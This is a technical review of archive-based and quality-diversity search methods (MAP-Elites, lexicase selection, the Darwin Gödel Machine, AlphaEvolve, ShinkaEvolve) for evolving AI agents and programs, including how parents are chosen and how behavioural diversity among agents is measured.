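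They compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behavior. Lexicase selection found longer knight's tours with 16 or 64 objectives. Both methods reached the goal in a deceptive maze, but lexicase selection got there faster. It failed with a single objective. The evidence is limited because they ran each method ten times on a few problems and did not test novelty search.

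Lehman and Stanley had answered an earlier form of this proposal in 2011, pointing out that splitting a score can make a problem harder as well as easier, and that several objectives can be deceptive just as one can. Defenders of novelty search can also reply that Boldi and colleagues' method still uses information about behavior. It divided the reward according to where in the maze the robot earned it, so a robot could become a parent by doing well in a place that others had not reached. However, dividing the reward by time instead worked about as well on the deceptive maze, which weakens this reply.

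*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists experiments, on problems from virtual creatures to soft robots, in which searching for many different good solutions also found a better single solution than searching only for the best one. These experiments don't show that a search has to measure diversity explicitly, which is the claim that Boldi and colleagues dispute. Boldi and colleagues agree that diversity supplies stepping stones, and they chose lexicase selection because it tends to preserve diversity, so their results don't support greedy search.

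The methods differ most in how they treat a design that is not yet the best at anything. If the 24-point agent solves every task that the 17-point agent solves, and seven more, lexicase selection will never choose the 17-point agent while both are in the population. Novelty search could still choose it for behaving differently, and an archive that keeps every working design could still return to it. Both methods would also spend turns on many designs that are no better at anything and never lead to a better one.

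## How quality-diversity archives work

A search that rewards both novelty and performance still needs a rule for which solutions compete with each other. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, repeat Lehman and Stanley's 2011 warning that ranking every creature by speed makes butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers. The search would drop even the fastest butterfly because it would lose to a slow bear. Quality-diversity search instead compares each solution only with others that behave similarly, producing a collection of solutions that behave differently and each perform well compared with similar ones.

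Such a collection can be useful in itself. A damaged robot, for example, can search its stored gaits for a new way to walk. For agent design, the more important claim is that keeping the collection also improves the best solution found. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, suggest that making an existing car design lighter might be quicker than inventing a new one. *Quality Diversity for Multi-task Optimization* (2020) describes the same idea as solving many tasks at once. If a robot needs a gait for reaching each point on the floor, every point is a separate task, and a gait that misses one point may be a good start for another.

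### MAP-Elites

The most popular quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which stores its solutions in a grid. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight.
2. The experimenter divides each descriptor into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell.
3. The search creates some random solutions, measures them and puts each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
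4. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there, which is called the cell's elite.
5. It measures the copy. If the copy's cell is empty, the search stores the copy there. If the cell is full, the copy replaces the elite only if it scores higher, and the search discards the loser.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

All parents after the random start come from this archive, and each elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, whatever its score.

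Suppose a search sorts robots into three heights (short, medium, tall) and three weights (light, mid-weight, heavy), which gives nine cells. The score is speed in centimeters per second. The first two robots are random, and each later one is a changed copy of an elite.

| Robot | Parent | Cell | Speed | Result | Filled cells | Sum of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | short, light | 4 | stored | 1 | 4 |
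| 2 | none | medium, mid-weight | 6 | stored | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | robot 1 | short, light | 5 | replaces robot 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | robot 2 | tall, mid-weight | 2 | stored | 3 | 13 |
| 5 | robot 2 | medium, mid-weight | 5 | discarded | 3 | 13 |
| 6 | robot 4 | tall, light | 9 | stored | 4 | 22 |
| 7 | robot 6 | medium, mid-weight | 8 | replaces robot 2 | 4 | 24 |

Coverage is the share of cells that the search has filled, here four out of nine, or 44%. Some cells may be impossible to fill because physics rules out a robot of that height and weight. Mouret and Clune therefore include in the total only the cells that at least one run of any algorithm in the comparison has filled. The QD-score is the sum of the scores in the archive, here 24. Neither number shows how good the best solution is. Robot 4 raised both, although it was the slowest so far.

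Robot 4 was also a stepping stone to robot 6. A greedy search would have kept building on robot 2, the fastest at the time, and could have reached robot 6 only by making both changes at once. Robot 7 is an example of what Mouret and Clune call goal switching, in which a descendant of one cell's elite takes over a different cell.

But the search discarded robot 5, even though it was faster than robot 4. MAP-Elites keeps a weak design only if the descriptors separate it from better ones. In the earlier example of two agents that solved 17 and 24 tasks, a grid would keep both only if they fell into different cells. Otherwise it would discard the agent that solved 17, which could later have led to a score of 35.

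### Archives without a grid

Lehman and Stanley had proposed a different method, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. It gives each solution two rewards, one for its distance from its 15 nearest neighbors and one for how well it performs compared with them. The search favors solutions with a good trade-off between the two. Like ordinary novelty search, it keeps a current population and an archive of past behaviors.

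Mouret and Clune argue that this makes the search hard to predict. The search is drawn to a sparse region until that region becomes crowded, then moves elsewhere and may later come back. Early in a run, a solution's nearest neighbors may also be very different from it, so the competition is not really local. In a grid, a new solution always competes with the elite of its own cell, and looking up that elite is much quicker than measuring distances to the whole population.

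Novelty search with local competition uses an unstructured archive. Such an archive typically compares a new solution with the nearest stored ones, and keeps it if it is far enough from them or better than the one it would replace. Because there are no cells, the experimenter doesn't have to fix the range of every descriptor in advance. A grid also becomes unmanageable with many descriptors. Dividing each of ten descriptors into three ranges, for example, gives 59,049 cells. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) describes one remedy, which is to spread a chosen number of points through the descriptor space and assign each solution to the nearest point.

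Mouret and Clune concede that MAP-Elites cannot be open-ended, because its grid is fixed and never gains kinds of cells that the original descriptors left out. In nature, by contrast, organisms can create new niches, as beavers do when they build ponds to which other species can adapt.

### Tests on networks, pictures and robots

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The descriptors were a network's connection cost and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate groups. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. With simulated soft robots, it filled far more of the grid than two other algorithms, but its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs.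 Mouret and Clune call all these data preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of the networks. Most elites had a parent nearby in the grid, but the complete lineages of four randomly chosen elites crossed large parts of it. This is consistent with designs from one region helping the search find better ones in another, but it doesn't show that passing through other regions was necessary. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which Mouret and Clune cite, is better evidence because MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions for the cells than separate searches that each aimed at a single cell.

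Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) revisited the problem of recreating pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, they report that quality-diversity search matched these pictures far better than a search guided only by similarity to the target. The result comes close to showing a stepping-stone effect because it compares the archive with a search that pursues the same goal directly.

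This comparison doesn't show that a grid is the best way to keep useful variety. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most such comparisons, including this one, use single-objective search as the baseline. Very few include methods that pursue several objectives, such as the lexicase selection that Boldi and colleagues tested.

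*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues, 2020) describes a search over simulated robots made of up to 20 blocks, some rigid and some with a motorized joint. The search changes both the body and the movements of the joints, and scores each robot by the distance it covers in 20 seconds. This problem is likely to be deceptive, because adding a block can spoil movements that suited the old body. A promising new body may therefore perform badly until the search has adjusted its movements.

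One study of robot design compared MAP-Elites with a search that rewarded only distance travelled and another that rewarded both distance and variety of bodies. The MAP-Elites grid had two descriptors, the number of rigid blocks and the number of jointed blocks. Each algorithm had 30 runs of 100,000 trials. MAP-Elites found significantly better robots than the other two, and it was the only one that consistently filled every cell.

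But an earlier study by the same team had found no difference in performance. The new version of MAP-Elites replaced random parent selection with a rule from Cully and Demiris that favors parents with a high "curiosity" score. A parent gains 1 point when the archive accepts its child and loses 0.5 when the archive rejects it. Nordmoen and colleagues credit this rule with the improvement, so in this case the search apparently had to both store varied designs and choose well among them.

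The ancestors of the MAP-Elites robots covered more of the grid than the ancestors of robots from the other searches, even though robots from the distance-only search had far more ancestors. A linear model using the ancestors' coverage and QD-score accounted for about 91% of the variation in the best distance. However, the ancestors' QD-score is itself a sum of distances, which weakens this evidence. The three algorithms also differed in other ways that could have affected both the ancestors and the result.

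Nordmoen and colleagues then moved the final populations to two harder environments with obstacles and continued each search for 50,000 trials. MAP-Elites again did best, but the other two searches did just as well when they started from the robots MAP-Elites had produced. The advantage evidently came from the stored collection, and a search that rewarded only distance could make full use of it. This suggests that a search could build an archive first and refine the best designs later. But the collection also contained better robots from the start, so its variety may not explain the whole advantage.

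Nadizar and colleagues tried to locate stepping stones in the history of a search using a search trajectory network, a map of the routes that lineages take. Ochoa's slides on the project while it was in progress, *Search Trajectories Illuminated* (2024), describe each node as a place in the space of behaviors and each arrow as a link from an ancestor to its offspring. Nadizar and colleagues identify stepping stones partly by betweenness centrality, which is high for a node that lies on many of the shortest routes between other nodes.

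One study compared MAP-Elites with a genetic algorithm on a navigation task, using polynomials, neural networks and formulas to steer the robot. MAP-Elites showed clearer evidence of stepping stones, especially with more "direct" and "local" representations. In a local representation, a small change tends to produce a small change in behavior. Agent code often lacks this property, since one faulty line can stop an agent from working. High centrality shows only that many lineages passed through a place, and they might have taken another route if that place had been unavailable.

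### A proof for two problems

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang prove that an archive can make a very large difference. They compare MAP-Elites with the (μ+1)-EA, which keeps μ solutions, as many as the grid has cells. The (μ+1)-EA makes a changed copy of a random solution and replaces the worst one if the copy is better. Both algorithms start with the same number of random solutions and change solutions in the same way, by switching each of n yes-or-no choices with probability 1/n. They differ only in which existing solutions a new one competes with.

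One of the two problems is set cover. Given m elements and n weighted sets, the aim is to choose sets that together contain every element at the lowest total weight. Suppose there are ten elements and eleven sets. One set contains all ten elements and weighs 2,048. Each of the other ten sets contains a different one of the elements and weighs 1, so the best choice is those ten sets, with a total weight of 10.

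Three light sets leave seven elements uncovered, so they score worse than the heavy set alone. The (μ+1)-EA tends to lose such partial solutions. If its population ends up containing only copies of the heavy set, it can improve only by switching all eleven choices at once, which has about a 1 in 285 billion chance. MAP-Elites uses the number of covered elements as its descriptor, so three light sets compete only with other choices that cover three elements. The search can then add one light set at a time until it covers all ten elements.

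The other problem is to choose at most k of n items when an item adds less benefit the more items have already been chosen. An example is choosing sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Here the descriptor is the number of items chosen. The table gives the results, where O(…) means the number of trials grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets.

| Problem | MAP-Elites, average number of trials | (μ+1)-EA on a hard example |
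|---|---|---|
| Choose at most k of n items | O(n²(log n + k)) to reach at least 63% of the best possible value | exponential in n to do better than slightly over 50% |
| Cover m elements with n weighted sets | O(mn(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min))) to get within a factor of ln m + 1 of the lowest weight | exponential in m and n to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the lowest weight |

In the second row, w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights of a single set. The 63% is 1 − 1/e, the best any algorithm can guarantee in polynomial time. The set cover guarantee is also the best possible up to a constant factor, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

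The exponential results are averages, and their proofs rely on a rare sequence of unlucky steps followed by a very long wait. In the example with eleven sets, that sequence has a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often the (μ+1)-EA gets stuck. In this example, the algorithm probably gets stuck often, because any choice that includes the heavy set scores better than every incomplete one.

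Much of the archive's success also depends on its descriptors. Counting covered elements arranges the cells in a sequence from nothing to a complete solution, with each cell one small change from the next. *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity for a Classical Path Planning Problem* studies a similar case, finding the shortest path between every pair of nodes in a network. Each pair has its own cell, and a shortest path is made up of shorter ones. A descriptor unrelated to progress, such as whether a set's number is odd or even, would provide no such sequence of steps.

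Qian and colleagues note that the known results for MAP-Elites, which uses a grid, match those for GSEMO, an algorithm that treats the descriptors as additional objectives. The proof therefore supports keeping partial solutions that a single score would reject, whether or not they are stored in a grid.

### Budgets and noise

Vassiliades and Mouret say that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Mouret and Clune's settings work out to about 20 million evaluations per run for the neural networks and 1.4 million for the soft robots. Agent searches often involve fewer than a hundred. Zhang and colleagues paid $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that price, the 100,000 evaluations in one run of the modular-robot experiment would cost $35 million. At $5 per agent for 60 Polyglot tasks, they would cost $500,000.

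With 80 trials, a grid of 100 cells would stay largely empty. Most working designs would enter the archive without having to beat another design, so the search would do little to favor better ones. If every trial added a design and the search picked parents uniformly, a design stored halfway through would be picked only 0.7 times on average by the end of the run. Few lineages would have time for the several changes needed to turn a weak design into a strong one. A grid of nine cells would use each elite as a parent more often, but it would also discard more of the weak designs that an archive is meant to keep.

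MAP-Elites can work with few trials when the problem is small. Mouret and Clune also used it on a real robot arm, with 64 cells and either 420 trials (according to their methods section) or 640 (according to the main text). It appeared to do better than random sampling and a systematic search through joint angles, though they had too little data for reliable statistics. But each solution consisted of only three joint angles, whereas an agent is a whole program.

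Better ways of changing solutions could also reduce the number of trials. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that elites in different cells tend to have much in common, and they propose a version of MAP-Elites that uses this similarity to find solutions in fewer trials. A language model that edits agents has a similar advantage over random mutation, because it has already learned much about what working programs look like. An agent search may therefore need fewer trials, and gain less from an archive, than the experiments with random mutation suggest.

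Noisy scores are a further difficulty when the solutions are agents. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only when a new solution scores higher, so an agent that gets a lucky score can keep its cell even when better agents are found.

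## What archives of agents keep and how they choose parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every child agent that can still edit code in its archive, and scores affect only how often an agent becomes a parent. An agent with a lucky score therefore cannot displace a better one, as it can in a MAP-Elites grid. Other searches that use language models keep fewer designs, or use the archive mainly to show the model earlier work.

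### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

Zhang and colleagues begin with an archive that holds one agent and its benchmark score. The search then works as follows:

1. It picks parents from the archive, two at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot. It can pick the same agent twice.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a task that the parent failed and requests one general improvement. Besides the log and the hidden tests, it sees the parent's code, its answer and the test results.
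3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code to carry out the request.
4. The child goes through the staged tests and, if it can still edit code, joins the archive with its score.
5. The search repeats these steps until it has produced 80 children.

About half the children in the main run worked, so the archive grew to roughly 40 agents. Keeping every agent takes almost no resources at that size.

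The tests on Polyglot differ from those on SWE-bench in two ways. A child takes the 50-task test only if it solves more than 40% of the first 10 tasks, so the scores of weaker agents are apparently based on only 10 tasks. The agents also run on o3-mini during the tests but on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edit themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving its own code, but this is a weaker assumption on Polyglot, where the score measures how well the scaffold works with a different model from the one that does the editing.

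### The parent rule

The search gives each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = [1/(1 + exp(−10(score − 0.5)))] × [1/(1 + number of working children)]

The chance that it picks an agent is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The left factor rises with the score, which runs from 0 to 1. The right factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a "novelty bonus", falls with each child that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

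| Score | Working children | Score factor | Children factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 22% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 72% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 6% |

Because the search has not used the second-best agent yet, that agent is more than three times as likely to become a parent as the best agent, which scores 0.50. A greedy search would always pick the best agent.

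The rule quickly shifts selection toward agents that are nearly as good as the best, but only slowly toward weak ones. After one working child, the agent at 0.50 is less likely to be chosen as a parent than an unused agent at 0.40. Only after ten working children is it less likely to be chosen than an unused agent at 0.20.

Weak agents can still be chosen as parents most of the time if there are many of them. If the best agent scores 0.50 and has four working children, and 20 agents that have never been parents each score 0.30, the search will pick the best one only 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so every route to a better design stays open if the search runs long enough. But in a run of 80 turns, an agent with a 1% chance per turn has a 45% chance of never becoming a parent.

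The rule also depends on noisy scores. On 60 tasks, a lucky error of one standard error could raise an agent's score from 0.40 to about 0.465 and its weight by about half. On 10 tasks, one extra success can raise a score from 0.30 to 0.40 and more than double the weight. A lucky agent loses its advantage as it has working children, unlike in a greedy search.

Children that cannot edit code don't lower their parent's weight, so the search may keep going back to an agent whose edits always break its children. The "curiosity" rule in Nordmoen and colleagues' robot experiments instead penalizes a parent for each rejected child. However, those experiments rejected any robot that didn't win a place in a grid, whereas an agent only has to work to be kept.

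### Why this is not quality-diversity search

The "novelty bonus" depends only on how many children an agent has, not on what the agent does. If the agent at 0.40 in the table makes a trivial edit and produces a near-copy of itself that also scores 0.40, the parent's weight halves, but the copy enters with a full bonus. The chance that one of the two becomes the next parent is now 79%, up from 72% for the original alone, although the archive contains nothing new. Novelty search would give the copy a score close to zero.

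The Darwin Gödel Machine has no behavior descriptor or cells, and designs never compete for a place in the archive. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as keeping a new agent if it is "interestingly new", but their pseudocode checks only whether the agent is valid. "Archive with broad sampling" is a more accurate description. Any variety comes from the changes the language models propose and from the search's tendency to choose parents it has used less often.

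This may be a sensible choice for a run too short to fill a large grid. Zhang and colleagues also didn't have to decide in advance which differences between agents matter. But they cannot credit the results to a search for diverse behavior, because the system never measures behavior. Two later systems change how parents are chosen. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants, and Group-Evolving Agents adds a measure of novelty.

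### An archive for the designer to read

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive only supplies parents. The models that plan and write a change see the parent's code but no other agents. In Meta Agent Search, an earlier system from Hu and colleagues, the meta agent reads the archive and can borrow from any agent in it, and no agent serves as a parent.

The prompt calls for "interestingly new" agents and leaves the judgment of novelty to a language model. The meta agent writes only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer, and a framework of fewer than 100 lines supplies the rest. The meta agent ran on GPT-4, while the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each search lasted 25 or 30 iterations.

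Hu and colleagues give an example of stepping stones from the search on visual puzzles. The best agent improved its answers with an elaborate feedback system whose parts had first appeared separately: varied feedback in iteration 5, experts who judged particular traits in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. The agents that introduced these ideas did not score well at the time. Hu and colleagues compare the later combination to crossover in evolution, where offspring inherit from two parents.

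In this way, a weak design could help without ever becoming a parent. However, the example comes from reading the agents in one search, and there is no record of which earlier agents influenced a new one. GPT-4 might have produced the same combination without seeing the three weak agents. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the search and show the meta agent only the best design so far.

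*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes a general form of this loop, with a separate step that selects which part of the archive the meta agent reads. The meta agent could read everything, only the top scorers, or a varied sample. This choice matters more as the archive grows, because a longer prompt costs more and may bury useful designs among poor ones. Hu and colleagues call their search algorithm relatively simple and suggest adding ideas from quality-diversity search.

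### Islands and cells in AlphaEvolve and its relatives

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs in general rather than agents. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. It took 15 mutations to develop the program that found the new method.

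At each step, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its archive for the model to improve, along with several others as "inspirations", and puts them all in the prompt with their scores. In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the model has to improve an image classifier that is 86.2% accurate, and also sees an earlier one that is 79.6% accurate.

Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs in several ways often improved the result even when only one score mattered. They suggest that programs scoring well on different measures have different structures, so showing them to the model leads to more varied proposals. Boldi and colleagues also split the objective to preserve variety, but in Novikov and colleagues' method, the varied programs can shape new ones by appearing in the prompt as well as by being chosen as parents.

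Novikov and colleagues say little about how AlphaEvolve selects which programs to keep in its archive. They say only that the archive was inspired by MAP-Elites and by island models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes this lack of detail. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve, says that the model mutates some of the better-performing programs, so the choice of parents apparently favors high scores.

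OpenEvolve, an open-source system, fills in the missing rules. As *ThetaEvolve* describes it, a new program joins its parent's island and competes for a cell there, as in MAP-Elites. A program's cell depends on features such as its complexity and how much it differs from other programs. A separate list keeps the top scorers from all the islands. According to *GAE* (2026), the model receives the parent together with several top programs, which the search picks separately.

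*RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval programs, places programs in a grid according to the length of their code and its edit distance from the rest of the population, meaning how many changes would turn one text into another. Both features describe a program's text instead of its behavior, so two programs that do the same thing can occupy different cells if one is padded with useless code.

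Islands address a weakness of the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent rule, under which most parents can come from one family of similar agents. A family on one island cannot reduce how often agents on other islands are chosen as parents, except through the programs that migrate. In *RankEvolve*, the best programs on each island move to neighboring islands at fixed intervals, but no program can migrate twice. Islands also divide the budget, so a run of 80 children on five islands would leave only 16 for each.

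DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), picks programs to improve from one store and inspirations from another. The first holds up to 25 programs on five islands. The second holds ten of the best programs, and DeepEvolve shows the model five of them, always including the current best. This second store follows MAP-Elites but, unlike the original algorithm, describes programs by their performance as well as by their complexity and diversity.

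There is some evidence that these arrangements help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested its system on problems such as packing circles into a rectangle and concluded that it needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results. Migration between islands also mattered a great deal, but too much of it made the populations more alike and worsened the results. However, a computer can score a packing of circles exactly and with little computation. Scores for agents are noisy and take much more computation to obtain, so the same rules may not give the same advantage in a search for agents.

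### ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) shares an author, Lange, with the Darwin Gödel Machine and adapts that system's parent rule for a search over programs. The rule still divides a program's weight by one plus its number of children, but it compares each score with the median on the program's island instead of a fixed 0.5. It therefore works with any kind of score, and half the programs are always at or above the midpoint. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the best agent only reached the midpoint of 0.5.

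ShinkaEvolve also offers a simpler rule that ranks programs by score and gives the program at rank r a weight of 1/r^α. With three programs and α = 1, their chances of being chosen as a parent are 55%, 27% and 18%. Setting α to zero gives every program the same chance, while a very large α makes the search greedy.

The archive has a fixed size, and its islands all start from the same program. Programs sometimes migrate between islands, but the best one on each island stays there. To write a child, the model receives the parent, some of the top programs, some random ones, and advice from another model that periodically summarizes what has worked.

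A filter then looks for near-copies before the search tests them. It converts the new code into a list of numbers representing its content and compares this with the lists for other programs on the island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, where 1 would be identical, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Like the grid in *RankEvolve*, the filter compares code and not behavior. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such filter, although its tests are expensive.

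Lange and colleagues tested these parts on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. A greedy search, which always used the best program as the parent, improved quickly and then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving. Rejecting near-copies also helped substantially, but asking a language model for a second opinion added little. They say that the weighted rule won on all their tasks, but they plot the comparison only for circle packing. A packing's score is exact, so noise cannot explain why the greedy search stalled.

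Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to design agents for the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano and could query it at most ten times per question. After 75 generations, the search found an agent that makes seven queries per question. Three "experts" solve the problem in different ways, three reviewers criticize their solutions, and an "editor" writes the final answer. This agent beat simple hand-designed agents and also helped on questions from 2025. The result shows that the method can design useful agents, but they don't report what a greedy search would have found on the same task.

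The table compares the systems.

| System | What the archive keeps | How the search picks a parent | What the model sees when it writes a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | every child that can edit code | by score and number of working children | the parent's code and a request based on a failed task |
| Meta Agent Search | earlier agents with their scores | it has no parents | agents from the archive |
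| AlphaEvolve | scored programs, under rules inspired by MAP-Elites and islands | exact rule unpublished, but favors better programs | the parent and several earlier programs |
| OpenEvolve | the best program in each cell of each island, and a list of top scorers | by sampling from the archive | the parent and several top programs |
| ShinkaEvolve | a fixed number of programs on islands | by rank, or by score and number of children | the parent, top programs, random programs and advice |

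### Four jobs of an archive

An archive can help a search in four ways, and they require different things of it.

The simplest use of an archive is to let the search return to an earlier agent after a bad change. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their system that keeps only the latest working agent, so one harmful edit holds back every agent built after it. Keeping a single copy of the best agent, as greedy search already does, would solve this problem.

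An archive can also spread risk. The top scorer may have scored well by luck, or it may be a dead end. If a third of promising designs are dead ends, a search that builds on only one has a one in three chance of getting stuck. If it divides its turns among three unrelated designs, the chance that all three are dead ends is 1 in 27, though each gets fewer turns. In a related example, the search run by Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to build a more precise editing tool, and these performed very differently. Keeping a handful of good designs would be enough to spread risk in this way.

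Preserving stepping stones is more demanding than spreading risk, because the archive has to keep designs that look weak and the search has to build on them later. A fixed-size archive that drops its lowest-scoring designs can spread risk but will lose many of these stepping stones. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps all its working agents, although it may never choose most of them as parents.

Finally, an archive can give the model information about earlier designs. The model can copy an idea from a weak design while it improves a strong one, so even a search with a greedy parent rule could benefit from keeping weak designs. Meta Agent Search relies entirely on this use of its archive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child gets information from earlier designs only through the code it inherits from its parent.

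Outperforming a search that keeps only the latest agent is weak evidence that stepping stones help, because an archive could score higher just by allowing the search to undo bad changes. Zhang and colleagues' greedy version, which scored 39.7% on SWE-bench against 50.0% for the full system, is a better comparison because it can also undo them. But the full system could have scored higher because it spread risk. To distinguish this effect from that of stepping stones, researchers would need to test another version that picks parents only from the few highest scorers.

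## Measuring behavioral diversity among agent programs

A search that rewards novelty needs a behavior descriptor. For a robot in a maze, its final position is enough, but an agent has no such obvious feature. A search could compare agents by their source code, the steps they take on each task, or which tasks they solve.

The same agent can, by chance, take different steps and solve different tasks when it repeats a test. It therefore seems fair to say that two agents behave differently only if the difference between them is larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent.

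Behavioral diversity is especially hard to measure in two cases. In the first, agents with different code behave the same way. Suppose a child agent gains a routine for retrying failed edits, but the routine never runs because its condition contains a mistake. The child still behaves exactly like its parent. In the second, agents reach equal scores by different methods. One might write a test that reproduces a bug before it edits anything, while another writes three fixes and has a model choose among them. If each solves 25 of 50 tasks, the difference doesn't show in their scores.

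### Code, embeddings and counts

The descriptors that take the least compute come directly from the code. A search can compare two programs word by word, or compare their syntax trees, which represent each program's structure. It can also compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the programs, as ShinkaEvolve does to filter out near-copies.

*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested such measures on 30 pairs of short algorithms, including methods for sorting lists and searching trees. It also introduced and tested BehaveSim, which compares the steps that two algorithms take. The table gives average similarities for some of the measures, where 1 means identical. A good measure of behavior should give a high value only in the "different code, same steps" column.

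| Measure | Similar code, different steps, same result | Similar code, different steps and results | Different code, same steps | Different code and steps, same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embedding (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Final result | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full execution trace, as an embedding (Jina) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
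| BehaveSim | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Every code measure that Zhang and Lu tried wrongly rated programs with similar code but different steps as more alike than programs with different code but the same steps. One pair of route planners differs only in that one program goes to the nearest city and the other to the farthest, so their syntax trees match perfectly.

Zhang and Lu also found the opposite problem among programs written by a language model, where different code produced the same behavior. One program was supposed to weigh a city's distance against its future potential, but a bug set every potential to zero. Another gave distance so much weight that no other factor affected its choice. Both programs simply went to the nearest unvisited city.

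*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) uses embeddings in a search over agent designs in which several copies of a model work together on a question. An embedding model turns each design's name and code into 12 numbers. The search groups designs with similar numbers, picks parents from the best in each group, and regroups the whole population every generation. The distance at which groups stay separate determines how large they are. If the groups are too small, nearly every design is the best in its group and selection has little effect, but if they are too large, the search explores only a few kinds of design. Rosser and Foerster settled on a distance of 0.7.

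When the search optimized test scores alone, its best designs did slightly better than those of Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search. But Rosser and Foerster's experiments compare different objectives, including one for safety, and use the same descriptor throughout, so they don't show that designs in different groups behave differently. Because the embedding includes a design's name, even renaming the design could move it to another group.

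Structural counts are another option. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, combine an embedding with a program's length, its number of branches, and its style, such as recursive or iterative. The embedding and the other features shared little information, so using both distinguishes more programs. But this descriptor separates a recursive algorithm from an iterative version that takes the same steps, one of the cases where code measures fail. Guo and colleagues tested it on short programming exercises and creative writing, not on agents.

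A search could instead measure what an agent does during a run, such as how many times it calls the model or how many dollars it spends. Code that never runs would not affect these measures. However, agents that work differently could make the same number of calls. The mathematics agent that ShinkaEvolve found divides its seven calls among different roles, while another agent could use seven calls to make independent attempts and submit the most common answer. An agent could also raise its count with useless calls.

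### Comparing steps

BehaveSim compares how two algorithms build up a solution. It works as follows:

1. Run both algorithms on the same problem from the same starting point, and record the partial solution after each step.
2. Measure the distance between partial solutions on a scale from 0 to 1. For two routes, this is the number of edits that turn one into the other, divided by the largest possible number.
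3. Match the steps of the two sequences in order, so that the total distance between matched steps is as small as possible. One step can match several, because one algorithm may take longer than the other.
4. Divide the total by the length of the shorter sequence and subtract the result from 1.
5. Average the similarity over many problems and starting points.

BehaveSim ranked Zhang and Lu's pairs of programs correctly, with 1.00 for different code that takes the same steps and lower values for the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zhang and Lu chose the pairs and define behavior as the sequence of partial solutions, which is what BehaveSim measures. The two groups with similar code also had only three pairs each.

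Zhang and Lu ran a more useful test by adding BehaveSim to FunSearch to see whether it improved the search. FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups called islands. A new program normally joins its parent's island, but in their version it joins the island whose programs behave most like it. They ran both versions three times on each of three problems. On the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find a short route through many cities, the best programs from ordinary FunSearch produced routes 25.2% longer than the best known, compared with 17.4% with BehaveSim. The gains on the other two problems were small compared with the variation between runs.

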